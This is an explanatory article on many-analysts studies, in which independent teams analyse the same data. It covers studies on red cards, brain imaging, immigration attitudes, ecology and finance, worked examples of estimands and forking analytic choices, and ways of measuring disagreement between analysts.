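# Many-analysts studies and the lack of a single correct interpretation of data

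## What an analyst has to decide between data and conclusion

In a many-analysts study, independent analysts receive the same data and the same question, and the organisers compare their results. Researchers in fields from economics to neuroscience have found in such studies that trained analysts often reach different estimates and sometimes opposite conclusions. In 2026 researchers found the same when AI agents did the analysis.

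The many-analysts method is old. In 1857, the Royal Asiatic Society asked four scholars to translate an unseen Assyrian inscription separately, to test whether the language had been deciphered (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021, *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies*). The four translations matched almost perfectly. Statistical analysis is less likely to produce such agreement, because an analyst has to make many decisions by judgement between receiving the data and drawing a conclusion.

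### Two correct answers from one payroll

In an invented example, a firm employs 100 women and 100 men in two grades. Junior staff earn 30,000 a year and senior staff 50,000, whatever their sex. Most of the women are junior and most of the men are senior.

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior staff | 70 people at 30,000 | 30 people at 30,000 | 0 |
| Senior staff | 30 people at 50,000 | 70 people at 50,000 | 0 |
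| Average, all staff | 36,000 | 44,000 | 8,000 |

Suppose someone asks two analysts whether a firm pays women less than men. One compares the average pay of all women and all men and reports that women earn 8,000 less, or 18% of the men's average. The other compares women and men in the same grade and reports no gap. Neither has made a mistake, because the question could refer to either comparison.

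An estimand is the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate, as distinct from the method used to estimate it. *What Is Your Estimand?*, an article on quantitative research, urges authors to state this quantity "in precise terms that exist outside of any statistical model". At the invented firm, each analyst would write either "the difference in average pay between all women and all men" or "the difference in pay between women and men of the same grade" before calculating anything. If both skip this step, readers will think the two analysts disagree about the firm.

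Whether an analyst should compare men's and women's pay within grades, so as to compare like with like, depends on how people become senior. If managers pass women over for promotion, then the grades are one way discrimination lowers women's pay, and an analyst who holds grade constant removes the effect the question was about. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, raises this objection to pay gaps adjusted for occupation. It notes that occupation and industry account for about half of the overall gap between men's and women's wages, but that discrimination may be part of what sorts women and men into different occupations. If the men at the invented firm are senior only because they joined earlier, the objection is much weaker. The payroll does not record why people are senior, so the analyst has to bring in an assumption from outside the data.

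### A fork at every stage

A fork is a point in an analysis where an analyst could defend two or more options. A specification is one complete path through the forks, from raw data to estimate. Forks are easy to see in pay statistics because Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, documents the choices it makes in producing them.

An analyst first has to decide what the question means. The headline figure, which Eurostat (2026) calls the unadjusted gender pay gap, is the difference between men's and women's average gross hourly earnings as a percentage of men's. Leythienne and Pérez-Julián (2022), in the Eurostat working paper *Gender pay gaps in the European Union*, caution that this figure is broader than equal pay for equal work, because it also reflects the different jobs that women and men do. An analyst studying equal pay therefore has to adjust the figure, but may prefer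 to leave it unadjusted when studying how the labour market as a whole treats women.

Then the analyst has to turn a concept into a measurement. Pay can mean hourly or annual earnings, and the annual gap will be wider wherever women work fewer paid hours. "Typical" pay can mean the average or the median, the middle value when everyone is ranked by pay. At the invented firm the median woman is junior and the median man is senior, so the gap between the medians is 20,000, a third defensible answer from the same 200 salaries.

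Cleaning the data means deciding which records count. Eurostat's figure covers only enterprises with ten or more employees and leaves out agriculture and public administration. In their own analysis, Leythienne and Pérez-Julián also dropped apprentices. Some of these exclusions are practical, because not every member state supplies data on public administration. Analysts must also decide whether to keep outliers, which are values far from the rest. If the invented firm also had a male managing director earning 1,000,000, the average gap would rise from 8,000 to about 17,500. An analyst could keep him because he is on the payroll, or exclude him because one man's salary should not double a figure about 200 other people.

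The analyst then chooses a model, an equation that relates the outcome to other variables. Leythienne and Pérez-Julián related the logarithm of hourly earnings to age, education, occupation, years with the employer, type of contract, working time, and the sector, size, ownership and region of the enterprise. They fitted the equation separately for men and women. They then used a standard technique, the Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition, to separate the part of the gap that comes from differences in these characteristics from the part that comes from different pay for the same characteristics. They removed the square of job experience from the equation in seven countries, including France, Italy and Spain, because its coefficient there was not statistically significant. Another analyst might have kept it everywhere, so that every country's figure came from the same equation. National statisticians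 sometimes have more variables to adjust for, and their results, according to the working paper, can differ substantially from the EU's.

The analyst's last decision is how to word the conclusion. Suppose a survey shows that women earn less than men with the same recorded characteristics. This may be unequal pay for equal work. It may also be that the survey's job categories are broad and women are concentrated in the worse-paid jobs within them. An analyst could describe the same number as "women receive less for the same work" or "part of the gap remains unexplained", and the two descriptions would lead readers to quite different views.

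The number of possible analyses grows quickly with the number of decisions. Four decisions with two options each make 16 specifications, as in an example from Aczel and colleagues, and ten such decisions make 1,024. All the specifications may lead to the same conclusion, or some may lead to the opposite one, and an analyst who runs only one cannot tell which is the case. Aczel and colleagues describe two articles in the journal *Surgery* that used the same dataset to ask whether using a retrieval bag in keyhole appendix removal reduces infections. The teams included different patients, defined the outcome differently and adjusted for different variables. One team reported that the bag reduced infections and the other reported that it did not. Aczel and colleagues judge both analyses reasonable.

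Some differences between analysts come from coding errors rather than defensible choices. A wrong estimate can look much like an unusual but sound one until somebody reads the code.

### Standard errors, p-values and effect sizes

Analysts report an estimate together with a measure of its uncertainty. Suppose the 200 staff are a random sample from a much larger company. Another 200 would have produced a slightly different average gap. The standard error, here about 1,300, is the typical size of that variation from sample to sample. The p-value is the probability that a sample would show a gap at least as large as this one if the company as a whole had none. For a gap of 8,000 with a standard error of 1,300, it is far below one in a million. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is under 0.05.

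The effect size measures how large the gap is, which neither number does. It can be in plain units (8,000 a year) or on a standard scale. Cohen's d, a common standardised version, divides the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far individuals lie from their group's average. At the invented firm that is 8,000 divided by about 9,200, or 0.87. The standard scale lets researchers compare a difference in pay with a difference in, say, test scores.

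The standard error measures only sampling variation within one specification. If the analysts drew 20,000 staff instead of 200, it would fall to about 130, but the average gap and the gap within grades would still differ by 8,000 because they are different estimands.

### How a many-analysts study works

One analyst sees one path, so an obvious remedy is to ask several. The guidance by Aczel and colleagues, which 50 methodologists worked on, describes how to do this. A lead team chooses the dataset and the question and supplies a codebook that explains each variable. It keeps its preferred analysis and its expectations to itself. The analysts do not discuss their work with one another until all have submitted. Each submits results, commented code, a conclusion and an explanation of how the conclusion follows from the results, and the lead team publishes all of it.

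One additional analyst can be enough to show that a dataset allows opposite conclusions, as happened by accident in the appendix papers, but organisers need many more to estimate how widely results vary.

It is hard to decide how much of an original study to show the people reanalysing it. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) had at least five analysts re-examine one claim from each of 100 published studies. They gave every analyst the original article, including its methods, because authors often mix theory and analysis in the same passages, so removing the analysis may also remove what the claim meant. This makes the analysts less independent, since reading the original method may draw them towards it, though the project's organisers also suspect that some may have wanted to produce something new.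 Nobody knows which of these opposing pressures was stronger.

The same project gave each analyst two tasks. In one, analysts could run as many analyses as they liked but had to reach a single conclusion about the claim. In the other, they followed instructions on matters such as exclusions and produced a single statistical result that the organisers could compare with a specific number in the original article. The organisers converted these results to Cohen's d, except for types that did not allow it, such as those from logistic regression (a model for yes-or-no outcomes). Other volunteers then judged whether the scientific community would accept each analysis. They read descriptions of the methods and results but did not check the scripts for errors, so their approval is better evidence that a method was defensible than that the analyst carried it out correctly.

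A many-analysts study is easily confused with a reproduction or a replication. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same question with their own data. Older papers may use these terms differently, since some disciplines define them in contradictory ways. The Center for Open Science, an American non-profit, uses the word robustness when the data are the same but the analysis differs, and this is what a many-analysts study measures. At the invented firm, a reproduction would return 8,000 again. A replication would average the payroll of another firm, or of another year, in the same way. A many-analysts study would give the original payroll to thirty people, and would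 probably get back some mixture of 8,000, 20,000 and zero.

A claim can therefore pass one of these checks and fail another. SCORE, a large research programme on the credibility of the social and behavioural sciences, applied all three, and the Center for Open Science reports that the results were only modestly correlated. Replication in particular is a poor substitute for a second analyst, because a replicating team deliberately repeats the original analysis, or one very close to it.

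A single team can also explore different analytic choices through a multiverse analysis, in which it runs many defensible specifications and reports all the results. This is easier than recruiting dozens of analysts, and it is often the only option when the data are confidential. But the analysis includes only the choices the team thought of, so it can miss options that independent analysts would bring.

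### Why interpretation is hard to reward

The forks matter for artificial intelligence because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a scoring procedure gives the answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. The training therefore depends on the scores being right. A program can score a mathematics answer by comparing it with a known solution, called the reference answer, and can score computer code by running unit tests, which are short checks that a function returns the correct output for a given input. Two competent people will rarely disagree about whether such an answer is correct, but they can easily disagree about an interpretation of data. If the reference answer for the invented payroll is 8,000, the procedure will mark down a model that reports no gap within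 grades, even if it names its estimand and gets every figure right. If the reference answer is zero, the procedure will mark down an equally careful model that reports 8,000. Developers face this problem whenever they reward agreement with one answer to a question that leaves a fork open.

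## Studies in which many teams analysed one dataset

Giving real data to trained analysts is a better test of whether they disagree than using an invented payroll, which anyone can design to produce disagreement. Since 2018, researchers in several fields have published the results of such tests.

### Skin tone and red cards

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. A red card sends a player off and leaves his team one short for the rest of the match. Referees often have to judge whether a foul was deliberate, and prejudice could influence that judgement.

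The organisers obtained records from a sports statistics company on the 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in the 2012–13 season, and on the 3,147 referees they had played under during their careers. Each of the dataset's 146,028 rows paired one player with one referee and gave the number of matches the player had played under that referee and the number of red cards he had received in them. Two raters who did not know the research question graded skin tone on a five-point scale from photographs, which the organisers had for 1,586 players. The organisers fixed the outcome (red cards) and the main measurement (skin tone) before any team began. They left each team to choose its statistical model, exclusions and covariates (the other variables it adjusted for).

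"Many Analysts, One Data Set" reports every team's result as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If a player with very light skin gets a red card in 4 of every 1,000 matches, the teams' median odds ratio of 1.31 implies that a player with very dark skin would get one in about 5.2 of every 1,000. The lowest estimate, 0.89, implies about 3.6, and the highest, 2.93, about 11.6.

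Twenty teams (69%) found a statistically significant positive effect and nine (31%) found no significant effect. No team found a significant effect in the other direction. Most teams were closer together than the extremes suggest, with 19 of the 29 estimates between 1.2 and 1.5. The outlying estimates were very imprecise. The team that reported 2.93 gave a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that its analysis could not rule out, of 0.11 to 78.66. The team with the largest estimate was therefore among the nine that found no significant effect. Another team found a significant effect with an estimate of 1.03, because its interval ran only from 1.01 to 1.05.

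All the teams took account of how many matches a player had played under a referee, but they used 21 different combinations of covariates. Player position was the only other covariate that more than half of the teams included (69%). Eleven teams included height, seven included age, six included goals scored, and three used no further covariates. There are arguments for including most of these covariates. For instance, defenders may foul more often than attackers, so if dark-skinned and light-skinned players tend to play in different positions, they could receive different numbers of red cards without any bias by referees.

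The teams' models also differed. Fifteen used logistic models, six used Poisson models, which are designed for counts, six used linear models and two used other kinds. The logistic and Poisson models tended to give larger estimates (medians of 1.34 and 1.36) than the linear ones (1.21). The 146,028 rows of data were not independent, because each player and each referee appeared in many of them. Some teams let the baseline rate of red cards vary by player or by referee. Eight adjusted their standard errors instead, and five did not account for the repeated players and referees.

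The analysts disagreed about whether including a player's club and league in the models was a defensible choice. The dataset listed each player's club and league when the organisers collected it, but his red cards came from his whole career. Once the teams could see one another's results, the leader of one team found that including club and league might explain some of the non-significant findings. The organisers asked the ten teams that had included these variables to rerun their models without them, and then let each team decide which version to submit as final. Daniel Molden, a co-author, strongly disagreed. He argued that using one year's club and league for many years of matches was a major mistake, not a defensible choice, because some 150 to 200 players per league move every year.

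The organisers found little evidence that differences between the analysts explained the spread in results. Among the nine teams with the most statistical expertise, 78% found a significant effect, against 68% of the others, and the estimates varied about as much in both groups. Team leaders' beliefs before they saw the data were only weakly related to what they found (a correlation of 0.14, which could easily be chance). Teams whose methods their peers rated more highly had a median estimate of 1.31, against 1.28 for the rest. Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the project in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (2021) because many readers had taken it as a verdict on social science as a whole.

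By the end, 78% of the analysts agreed that there was a positive relationship whose cause was unknown. They were much less confident in any particular cause. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that referee bias probably explained the relationship, and 4.2 to the statement that something unobserved did, such as players' behaviour. More analysis of the same records would not have settled the cause, because the dataset can be used to estimate the relationship but not to establish what causes it.

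Silberzahn and colleagues concluded that variation of this kind may be hard to avoid, even among experts with honest intentions. Their analysts had little reason to hunt for a significant result, because the organisers would publish whatever they found. Researchers usually guard against such hunting by preregistering, which means committing to an analysis plan before they see the data. Preregistration would not have narrowed the spread here, since each of the 29 teams could have preregistered a different plan.

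### Similar brain maps, different answers

Brain imaging involves many more steps between the raw data and the answer than the football study, in which teams worked on a finished table of numbers. For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave one functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) dataset to 70 teams, 69 of which had already published work that used the technique. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of activity in different parts of the brain.

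The scans came from 108 volunteers, who had accepted or rejected a series of gambles, each with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. Earlier studies had given conflicting results on how the brain responds to a possible loss. It might reduce activity in the regions that respond to gains, or it might activate regions associated with negative emotion, such as the amygdala. The organisers wrote nine hypotheses to test this, each about a brain region, an aspect of the gamble and a group of volunteers. The teams had up to 100 days to analyse the scans as they normally would and answer yes or no to each hypothesis. Every member signed an agreement not to discuss the results with anyone until the study was over.

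No two teams used the same workflow. Most teams (84%) found support for the hypothesis that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (a region behind the forehead) falls as the possible loss grows. Only 6% found support for each of three hypotheses about the amygdala, and between 21% and 37% did for each of the other five. Averaged over all nine hypotheses, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, where an even split would be 50%.

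These answers differed more than the analyses behind them because of the last few steps. A team first turns the scans into a statistical map of the brain, which is divided into more than 100,000 small cubes called voxels. Each voxel has a number that measures how strongly its activity tracks, say, the size of the possible gain. With so many voxels, some will show an apparent effect by chance, so the team sets a threshold and keeps only the voxels above it. It then checks whether any of these voxels lie inside the region that the hypothesis names. If two teams have identical maps with a peak of 4.0 in the right region, but one sets its threshold at 3.8 and the other at 4.2, the first will answer yes and the second no.

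For every hypothesis, a large group of teams had similar real maps, with an average correlation within the group of between 0.44 and 0.85. Even so, in the main group for the first hypothesis, 38% of the teams answered yes and the rest answered no. Applying the thresholds removed most of the similarity. Some teams had no active voxels left and others had tens of thousands, and the active areas of two teams typically overlapped by 6% or less.

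Different thresholds cannot be the whole explanation, however. When the organisers applied one threshold method and one definition of each region to all the original maps, the answers varied about as much as before. Presumably many of the effects were so close to the threshold that small differences between maps could change the answer. The feature most strongly associated with a yes was the smoothness of the map, meaning how similar neighbouring voxels were. Analysts usually blur their images on purpose, but the amount of deliberate blurring did not predict the answers. The smoothness associated with a yes seems to have come from other steps, such as how a team corrected for head movement.

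Some of the variation came from mistakes. For two of the hypotheses, seven teams' maps showed the opposite pattern to those of the main group. The organisers traced four of these to models that did not properly separate the effect of gain size from the general effect of doing the task.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also combined the maps from all the teams, accounting for the fact that they came from the same scans. The combined map supported four of the nine hypotheses, but most teams had answered no for three of those four. This suggests that the yes-or-no answers left out a good deal of information, although the combined map is not an independent check, since it would contain any error that most of the teams shared.

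The organisers also wanted to know whether researchers in the field expected this much disagreement. They set up two prediction markets in which people traded shares in each hypothesis. A share paid out according to the fraction of teams that had reported a significant result for that hypothesis, so its price showed what fraction the traders expected. One market was for members of the analysis teams, who knew their own results but not those of other teams, and the other was for outsiders. Each trader started with tokens worth 50 dollars.

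Both groups greatly overestimated how many teams would report the findings. The average price was 0.60 in the team members' market and 0.69 in the outsiders' market, while the actual average was below a third. The team members ranked the hypotheses in nearly the right order (the correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.96), perhaps because they tended to trade in line with their own team's results. The outsiders' ranking was only loosely related to the real one. The comparison is rough because each market covered only nine hypotheses, but it suggests that people who analyse a dataset can judge fairly well which findings are stronger, but are poor at predicting how many colleagues will report them.

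The organisers argued that brain imaging can still give dependable answers. They recommended that researchers share their unthresholded maps and analyse complex data in several ways, preferably with more than one team. Others have since used the same design with different instruments. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* describes 38 analyses of data from a technique that measures blood oxygen with near-infrared light. At least 80% of the teams agreed on five of the seven hypotheses about the volunteers as a group. *EEGManyPipelines* describes how 168 teams, totalling 396 researchers, tested one set of hypotheses on the same recordings of electrical activity from the scalp.

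### Immigration and support for social policy

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same survey data from a range of countries. The teams tested the hypothesis that more immigration reduces public support for government social policies, which political scientists and sociologists have long argued over. They first tried to reproduce a 2014 article on the question by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan. *The reliability of replications*, which covers that stage, explains that the organisers chose the article because it was highly cited, its data and code were freely available, two of the organisers had reproduced it themselves, and Brady and Finnigan consented.

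Each team then designed its own test of the hypothesis, and together they submitted over 1,200 models. Just over half of the estimates were not statistically different from zero. About 25% were significant and negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and about 17% were significant and positive, which would mean that immigration increases support for social policy. The teams in the football study also disagreed about whether there was an effect, but none of them found a significant one in the opposite direction.

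These shares are proportions of models, and teams submitted 17 models each on average. A team that ran many similar models therefore counts for more than a team that ran two, so the shares are not the proportions of teams that held each view.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the study tested several hypotheses rather than one. The data contained two measures of immigration, or four counting alternative sources, and six measures of support for policy, on jobs, healthcare, pensions, unemployment, redistribution and housing. Immigration could weaken support for unemployment benefits without affecting support for pensions, so two teams reporting these results would not contradict each other. Engzell thinks it would be overwrought to stop trusting social science on this evidence.

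Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agree that researchers should specify hypotheses more carefully, and count this among the lessons of their study. But they say their aim was to imitate a common situation, in which a social scientist has a hypothesis and a dataset that looks suitable and has to decide how to test one with the other, rather than to find the best test of the hypothesis. This answer seems fair as far as it goes, since published articles do make claims as broad as "immigration undermines support for social policy" and back them up with one or two of the available measures. But the spread in this study overstates how much analysts differ when they estimate the same quantity, because some of it comes from teams that picked different estimands.

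The organisers also drew a broader conclusion, that there is a "hidden universe of uncertainty", a phrase they used in the paper's title. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, a review of research reforms, summarises the argument that analysts make many decisions they regard as routine and hardly notice. Together, these decisions may make the results vary a great deal, even when the analysts are skilled and only want to be accurate.

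### Nestlings and seedlings

Many-analysts studies have been done in ecology as well as in social science and neuroscience. In *Same data, different analysts*, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recruited 174 teams to answer two questions from unpublished datasets: whether blue tit nestlings grow less when they have more siblings, and whether grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings.

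For the blue tits, the average estimate showed clearly that nestlings with more siblings grew less. But individual estimates ranged almost continuously from a large effect to none, and a few were statistically significant in the opposite direction. For the eucalyptus seedlings, the average estimate was close to zero, yet about a third of the estimates were statistically significant in one direction or the other. A team that published one of those would have reported a relationship that the teams as a group did not find.

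The organisers asked other researchers to review the methods. Gould and colleagues found that analyses with results far from the average were no more likely than others to have received poor reviews or to have used an unusual set of variables. While the study was still a preprint, The Conversation (2023) published advice from the project that researchers should run more than one analysis per article, report all of them, and explain how the findings depend on their choices.

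### When analysts also choose what to measure

Silberzahn's group had chosen the measures for its analysts. A follow-up, *Same data, different conclusions* (Schweinsberg, Feldman and colleagues, 2021), let its analysts choose the measures as well. The data came from discussions on Edge, an online forum where scientists and other intellectuals debated. The analysts tested the hypotheses that a woman contributes more when there are more women in the discussion and that people of higher status say more than people of lower status.

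Schweinsberg and colleagues let analysts measure status by job title, by the ranking of a person's institution, by citations, or by some combination. A young professor at a famous university ranks high on one of these measures and low on another, so the choice changes who counts as a high-status speaker before anyone fits a model. Analysts had to use a purpose-built platform to explain both the paths they took and the ones they rejected. The organisers then excluded submissions that contained statistical errors or lacked sufficient detail or working code, which left 29 analyses. The football study also had 29 teams, but it used a different dataset.

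The results varied more than those on red cards, and some analysts found significant effects in opposite directions for the same hypothesis. The organisers then ran a multiverse analysis of the analysts' choices and found that choices about how to measure the concepts explained variation in the results that statistical choices, such as which covariates to include, could not. Writing while this project was still under way, Silberzahn's group argued that when results converge this little, the scientific community should have no faith in the hypothesis, even if one or two teams find significant support for it with a defensible analysis.

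Speech can be measured in just as many ways, including by pitch, loudness and duration. In *Multidimensional Signals and Analytic Flexibility*, Stefano Coretta and colleagues (2023) gave 46 teams the same recordings and asked them whether speakers change their pronunciation to signal an unusual combination of words, such as "blue banana". The teams' estimates and interpretations varied substantially. As in the football study, the analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise and the ratings of their work explained little of the variation.

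In March 2026, 18 teams at a hackathon in Lisbon analysed the same electrode recordings from three brain areas of 18 mice. The organisers, who described the outcome in The Transmitter's *Eighteen teams analyzed the same neurophysiology dataset*, asked four multiple-choice questions. They made the questions vague on purpose, because researchers in the field face the same vagueness every day. One question was which brain area, if any, had the highest density of sharp-wave ripples, which are brief bursts of fast electrical activity.

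Twelve of the 17 teams that answered this question reported no difference between the areas, but they disagreed about what was in the recordings. Some of these teams had detected almost no ripples anywhere, and others had detected up to ten a minute in every area. Some identified a ripple by a threshold on the filtered signal, some also required a second kind of wave at the same moment, and some identified ripples by eye. Comparing only the final answers would have hidden this disagreement, just as comparing only the yes-or-no answers in the fMRI study would have hidden how similar the maps were.

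On two other questions, about how strongly areas or cells influence one another or act together, the teams split almost evenly across the options. They agreed much more on the fourth question, about how well something can be predicted from brain activity (neural decoding). The organisers suggest that this is because prediction accuracy is a well-defined number and most methods give roughly the same one. A similar event in 2025 had much the same results.

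This evidence is weaker than that from the other studies because it comes from a magazine article by the organisers, who give no estimates by team and conceal which answer was which. They plan to publish a paper on the full project, CON²PHYS, which has 15 questions, is open to any neuroscientist and accepts submissions until 30 November 2026.

### Differences in design

The analysts in these studies were mostly researchers who volunteered, and they had little to gain from one result over another. Schweinsberg made this point about his own analysts, according to his business school, ESMT Berlin. The hackathon's organisers find it worrying, since the same freedom must do more damage when somebody's career depends on a significant finding. Volunteers might also take less care over somebody else's project than over their own papers, although the football analysts, at least, knew that others would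 scrutinise their work.

The organisers left their analysts different amounts of freedom, as the table shows.

| Study | Size | What the organisers settled | What the answers looked like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silberzahn and colleagues | 29 teams | The outcome and the measure of skin tone | 20 found a significant effect, 9 did not |
| Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues | 70 teams | Region, task feature and group for each hypothesis | On average 20% of teams departed from the majority |
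| Breznau and colleagues | 73 teams | The hypothesis and the survey data | Significant estimates in both directions |
| Schweinsberg and colleagues | 29 analyses | Two hypotheses in words | Significant estimates in both directions |
| The Transmitter | 18 teams | Four deliberately vague questions | Near-even splits on two questions |

Vaguer questions probably produce more disagreement, but comparing these studies cannot prove it, because they also differ in field, data and the kind of answer required. The hackathon allows a better-controlled comparison, because the same people answered all four questions from the same recordings, and they agreed most on the best-defined one. However, it covered only four questions, and in the ecology study a clearly stated question still produced a wide range of estimates.

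The amount of contact between teams also varied. The fMRI teams worked under a confidentiality agreement. In the football study, each team received comments from about five others on its methods, but not its results, and could then change its analysis. Later the teams read and debated one another's full reports. This was contrary to the guidance by Aczel and colleagues that analysts should not discuss their work until all have submitted. Such contact probably brings results closer together, so the 29 teams might have disagreed more if they had worked in isolation. The group discussion does seem to have changed opinions, since team leaders' ratings of how likely it was that referees favour light-skinned players varied less after it than before.

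The organisers also chose their data for different reasons. The fMRI study began with a conflict between earlier findings, which its hypotheses address. Breznau's group wanted a prominent article that others could reproduce, on a question with a large literature. The ecologists used unpublished data, so no earlier result could steer the analysts. The hackathon's organisers looked for a subject on which analysts were likely to disagree. The Pre-COSYNE Brainhack page announcing the event says that the meanings of the field's core concepts "quietly drift from lab to lab", and the organisers already knew that consensus had been low at the 2025 event.

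Silberzahn's group thought its question was clear and fairly simple compared with those in neuroscience or economics, and took the spread of answers as a sign that analysts might disagree even more on harder questions. But the group also called its study a single case whose generality nobody had tested, and expected analysts to differ less over simple experiments with a few conditions and a few measured variables. None of the organisers of these studies drew their dataset at random from published research, so the studies show that wide disagreement can happen but not how often it does. Estimating how often requires a broad sample of studies, such as the 100 published claims that Aczel, Szaszi and their colleagues had analysts re-examine in 2026.

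## How large the disagreement is

How often analysts disagree depends on what counts as disagreement. Many-analysts studies use four main measures: the spread of the estimates, agreement on their sign, agreement on statistical significance, and agreement on the conclusion. The same results can look like consensus on one measure and a sharp split on another.

### Four measures of agreement

Suppose five analysts estimate the same effect from the same data and get 0.05, 0.12, 0.18, 0.22 and 0.30, each with a standard error of 0.10. All five estimates are positive, but only the two largest are significant at the 5% level, which requires an estimate at least 0.196 from zero. The standard deviation of the five estimates is about 0.10, so the analysts' choices change the estimate roughly as much as drawing a new sample would. Whether the analysts reach the same conclusion also depends on how each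 one words it. The analyst who got 0.18 could fairly report either "no significant effect" or "a positive effect that needs a larger sample to confirm".

The spread of the estimates keeps more information than the other measures, but organisers can calculate it only when the estimates are on a common scale, and one extreme result can dominate it. It also doesn't show whether the differences matter. A spread of 0.10 would matter to a government that will pay for a programme only if its effect exceeds 0.15, but not to one that needs an effect of 1.

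Whether estimates agree in sign does not depend on their size, so 0.01 and 2 count as agreeing, while 0.01 and −0.01 count as disagreeing. If the true effect is almost zero, analysts will split on its sign even if they all consider it negligible.

Significance depends on the precision of an estimate as well as its size. In the example above, an estimate of 0.20 would be significant but one of 0.19 would not. Even a very large estimate can fail to reach significance if it is imprecise enough, as happened to the team with the highest odds ratio in the football study.

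Agreement on the conclusion is the measure closest to what readers remember from an article. But analysts can reach the same conclusion even when their findings are quite different, as they did for the ripples at the Lisbon hackathon.

### Adding analysts' choices to the standard error

To include the analysts' choices as well as sampling variation, researchers add the two variances (a variance is the square of a standard deviation) and take the square root:

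total uncertainty = √(sampling variance + analytical variance) = √(σ² + τ²)

Here σ is the ordinary standard error, and τ is the standard deviation of the results that different defensible analyses would give. In the example both are 0.10, so the total uncertainty is √(0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.141. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which is ±0.196 with the ordinary standard error and ±0.277 with the total uncertainty. The analyst who got 0.22 would ordinarily report an interval from 0.02 to 0.42, which excludes zero. When the variation between analyses is included, the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.50 and includes zero.

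Collecting more data shrinks only σ. Four times as much data would halve σ to 0.05 but reduce the total only from 0.141 to 0.112. Even with unlimited data, the interval would still be ±0.196 because of the analysts' choices. Averaging several analysts' results shrinks the analytical variance but not the sampling variance, because all the analysts share one sample. The average of 25 independent analyses would have an interval of ±0.200, almost as narrow as if analysts never differed.

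Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, add variances for the choice of population and the choice of study design to the formula. They distinguish two aims a study can have. If the aim is to test whether a hypothesis holds for the population, design and analysis used, σ is enough. If the aim is to test whether it holds on average across all the populations, designs and analyses that researchers could have used, the total is needed. They see no reason why researchers should care more about one analysis than about the whole set of equally justifiable ones.

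That argument is convincing when the analyses are different ways of estimating one quantity, but much less so when they estimate different quantities. One analyst of the invented payroll found a gap of 8,000 and another found none, and the average of 4,000 is not the answer to either analyst's question. The formula would treat the difference between their results as uncertainty about a single number, when each analyst could be certain of a different one.

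### The finance study

The term "nonstandard error" comes from *Non-Standard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2024. It is the interquartile range of the estimates that different researchers obtain from the same data, meaning the width of the middle half of those estimates. The name refers to the lack of a standard path through the analysis. "Error" here means erratic, not mistaken, since Menkveld and colleagues hold that no path is right in an absolute sense. The nonstandard error would be zero if every researcher chose the same path, even if they all made the same mistake, so a low value is not evidence that the estimates are correct.

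The German stock exchange operator, Deutsche Börse, supplied 17 years of trading records for futures on the EuroStoxx 50, an index of large European companies. The organisers gave the records to 164 research teams. Each team tested the same six hypotheses and wrote a short paper, and another 34 researchers evaluated about ten papers each. About a third of the teams had a member who had published in a leading finance or economics journal, and just over half included an associate or full professor. The organisers estimated that the whole project took about 27 years of one person's time. Researchers have since repeated the design with AI agents.

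For each hypothesis, each team chose a measure and estimated its average percentage change per year. One hypothesis was that market efficiency, meaning how closely prices follow an unpredictable random walk, had not changed over time. The median estimate was a fall of 1.1% a year. The nonstandard error, measured as the interquartile range of the estimates, was 6.7 percentage points, and the middle 80% of estimates covered 27.3 points. One team reported an increase of 74,491% a year, which raised the mean to 446%. Menkveld and colleagues had chosen the interquartile range because a few extreme values hardly affect it.

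The teams' median standard error for this hypothesis was 2.5 points. Sampling error alone would spread the middle half of the estimates over about 3.4 points, and the nonstandard error was roughly twice that. For the other hypotheses, the nonstandard error was similar to the sampling error or somewhat smaller. It was smaller where the analysis probably involved fewer decisions, as in estimating a trend in market share. Menkveld and colleagues summarise the two kinds of error as similar in magnitude. Under a strict standard that allowed for the number of teams testing, between 6 and 125 of the 164 teams found a significant result, depending on the hypothesis.

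Some of the spread came from the time scales teams chose. Those who compared price movements over seconds and minutes tended to find that efficiency had declined, while some of those who compared days and months found that it had improved. Some of the spread came from averaging percentage changes. If a measure falls from 100 to 50 and then returns to 100, its percentage changes are −50% and +100%, which average +25% even though the measure is back where it started. Averaging logarithms of the changes avoids this problem. Menkveld and colleagues found that averaging percentage changes could add a great deal of noise when a team used daily changes to estimate an annual trend.

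### Quality and peer feedback

Later descriptions of this study conflict on whether better research produced less disagreement. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* cites it as finding that rated quality did not explain the results. In a November 2021 version, Menkveld and colleagues wrote that the size of nonstandard errors varied "only weakly" with the team's merits, the reproducibility of its work and its peer rating. But the 2023 version reports a substantial relationship, and the abstract of the published article, *Nonstandard Errors* (2024), says that nonstandard errors are smaller for more reproducible or more highly rated research.

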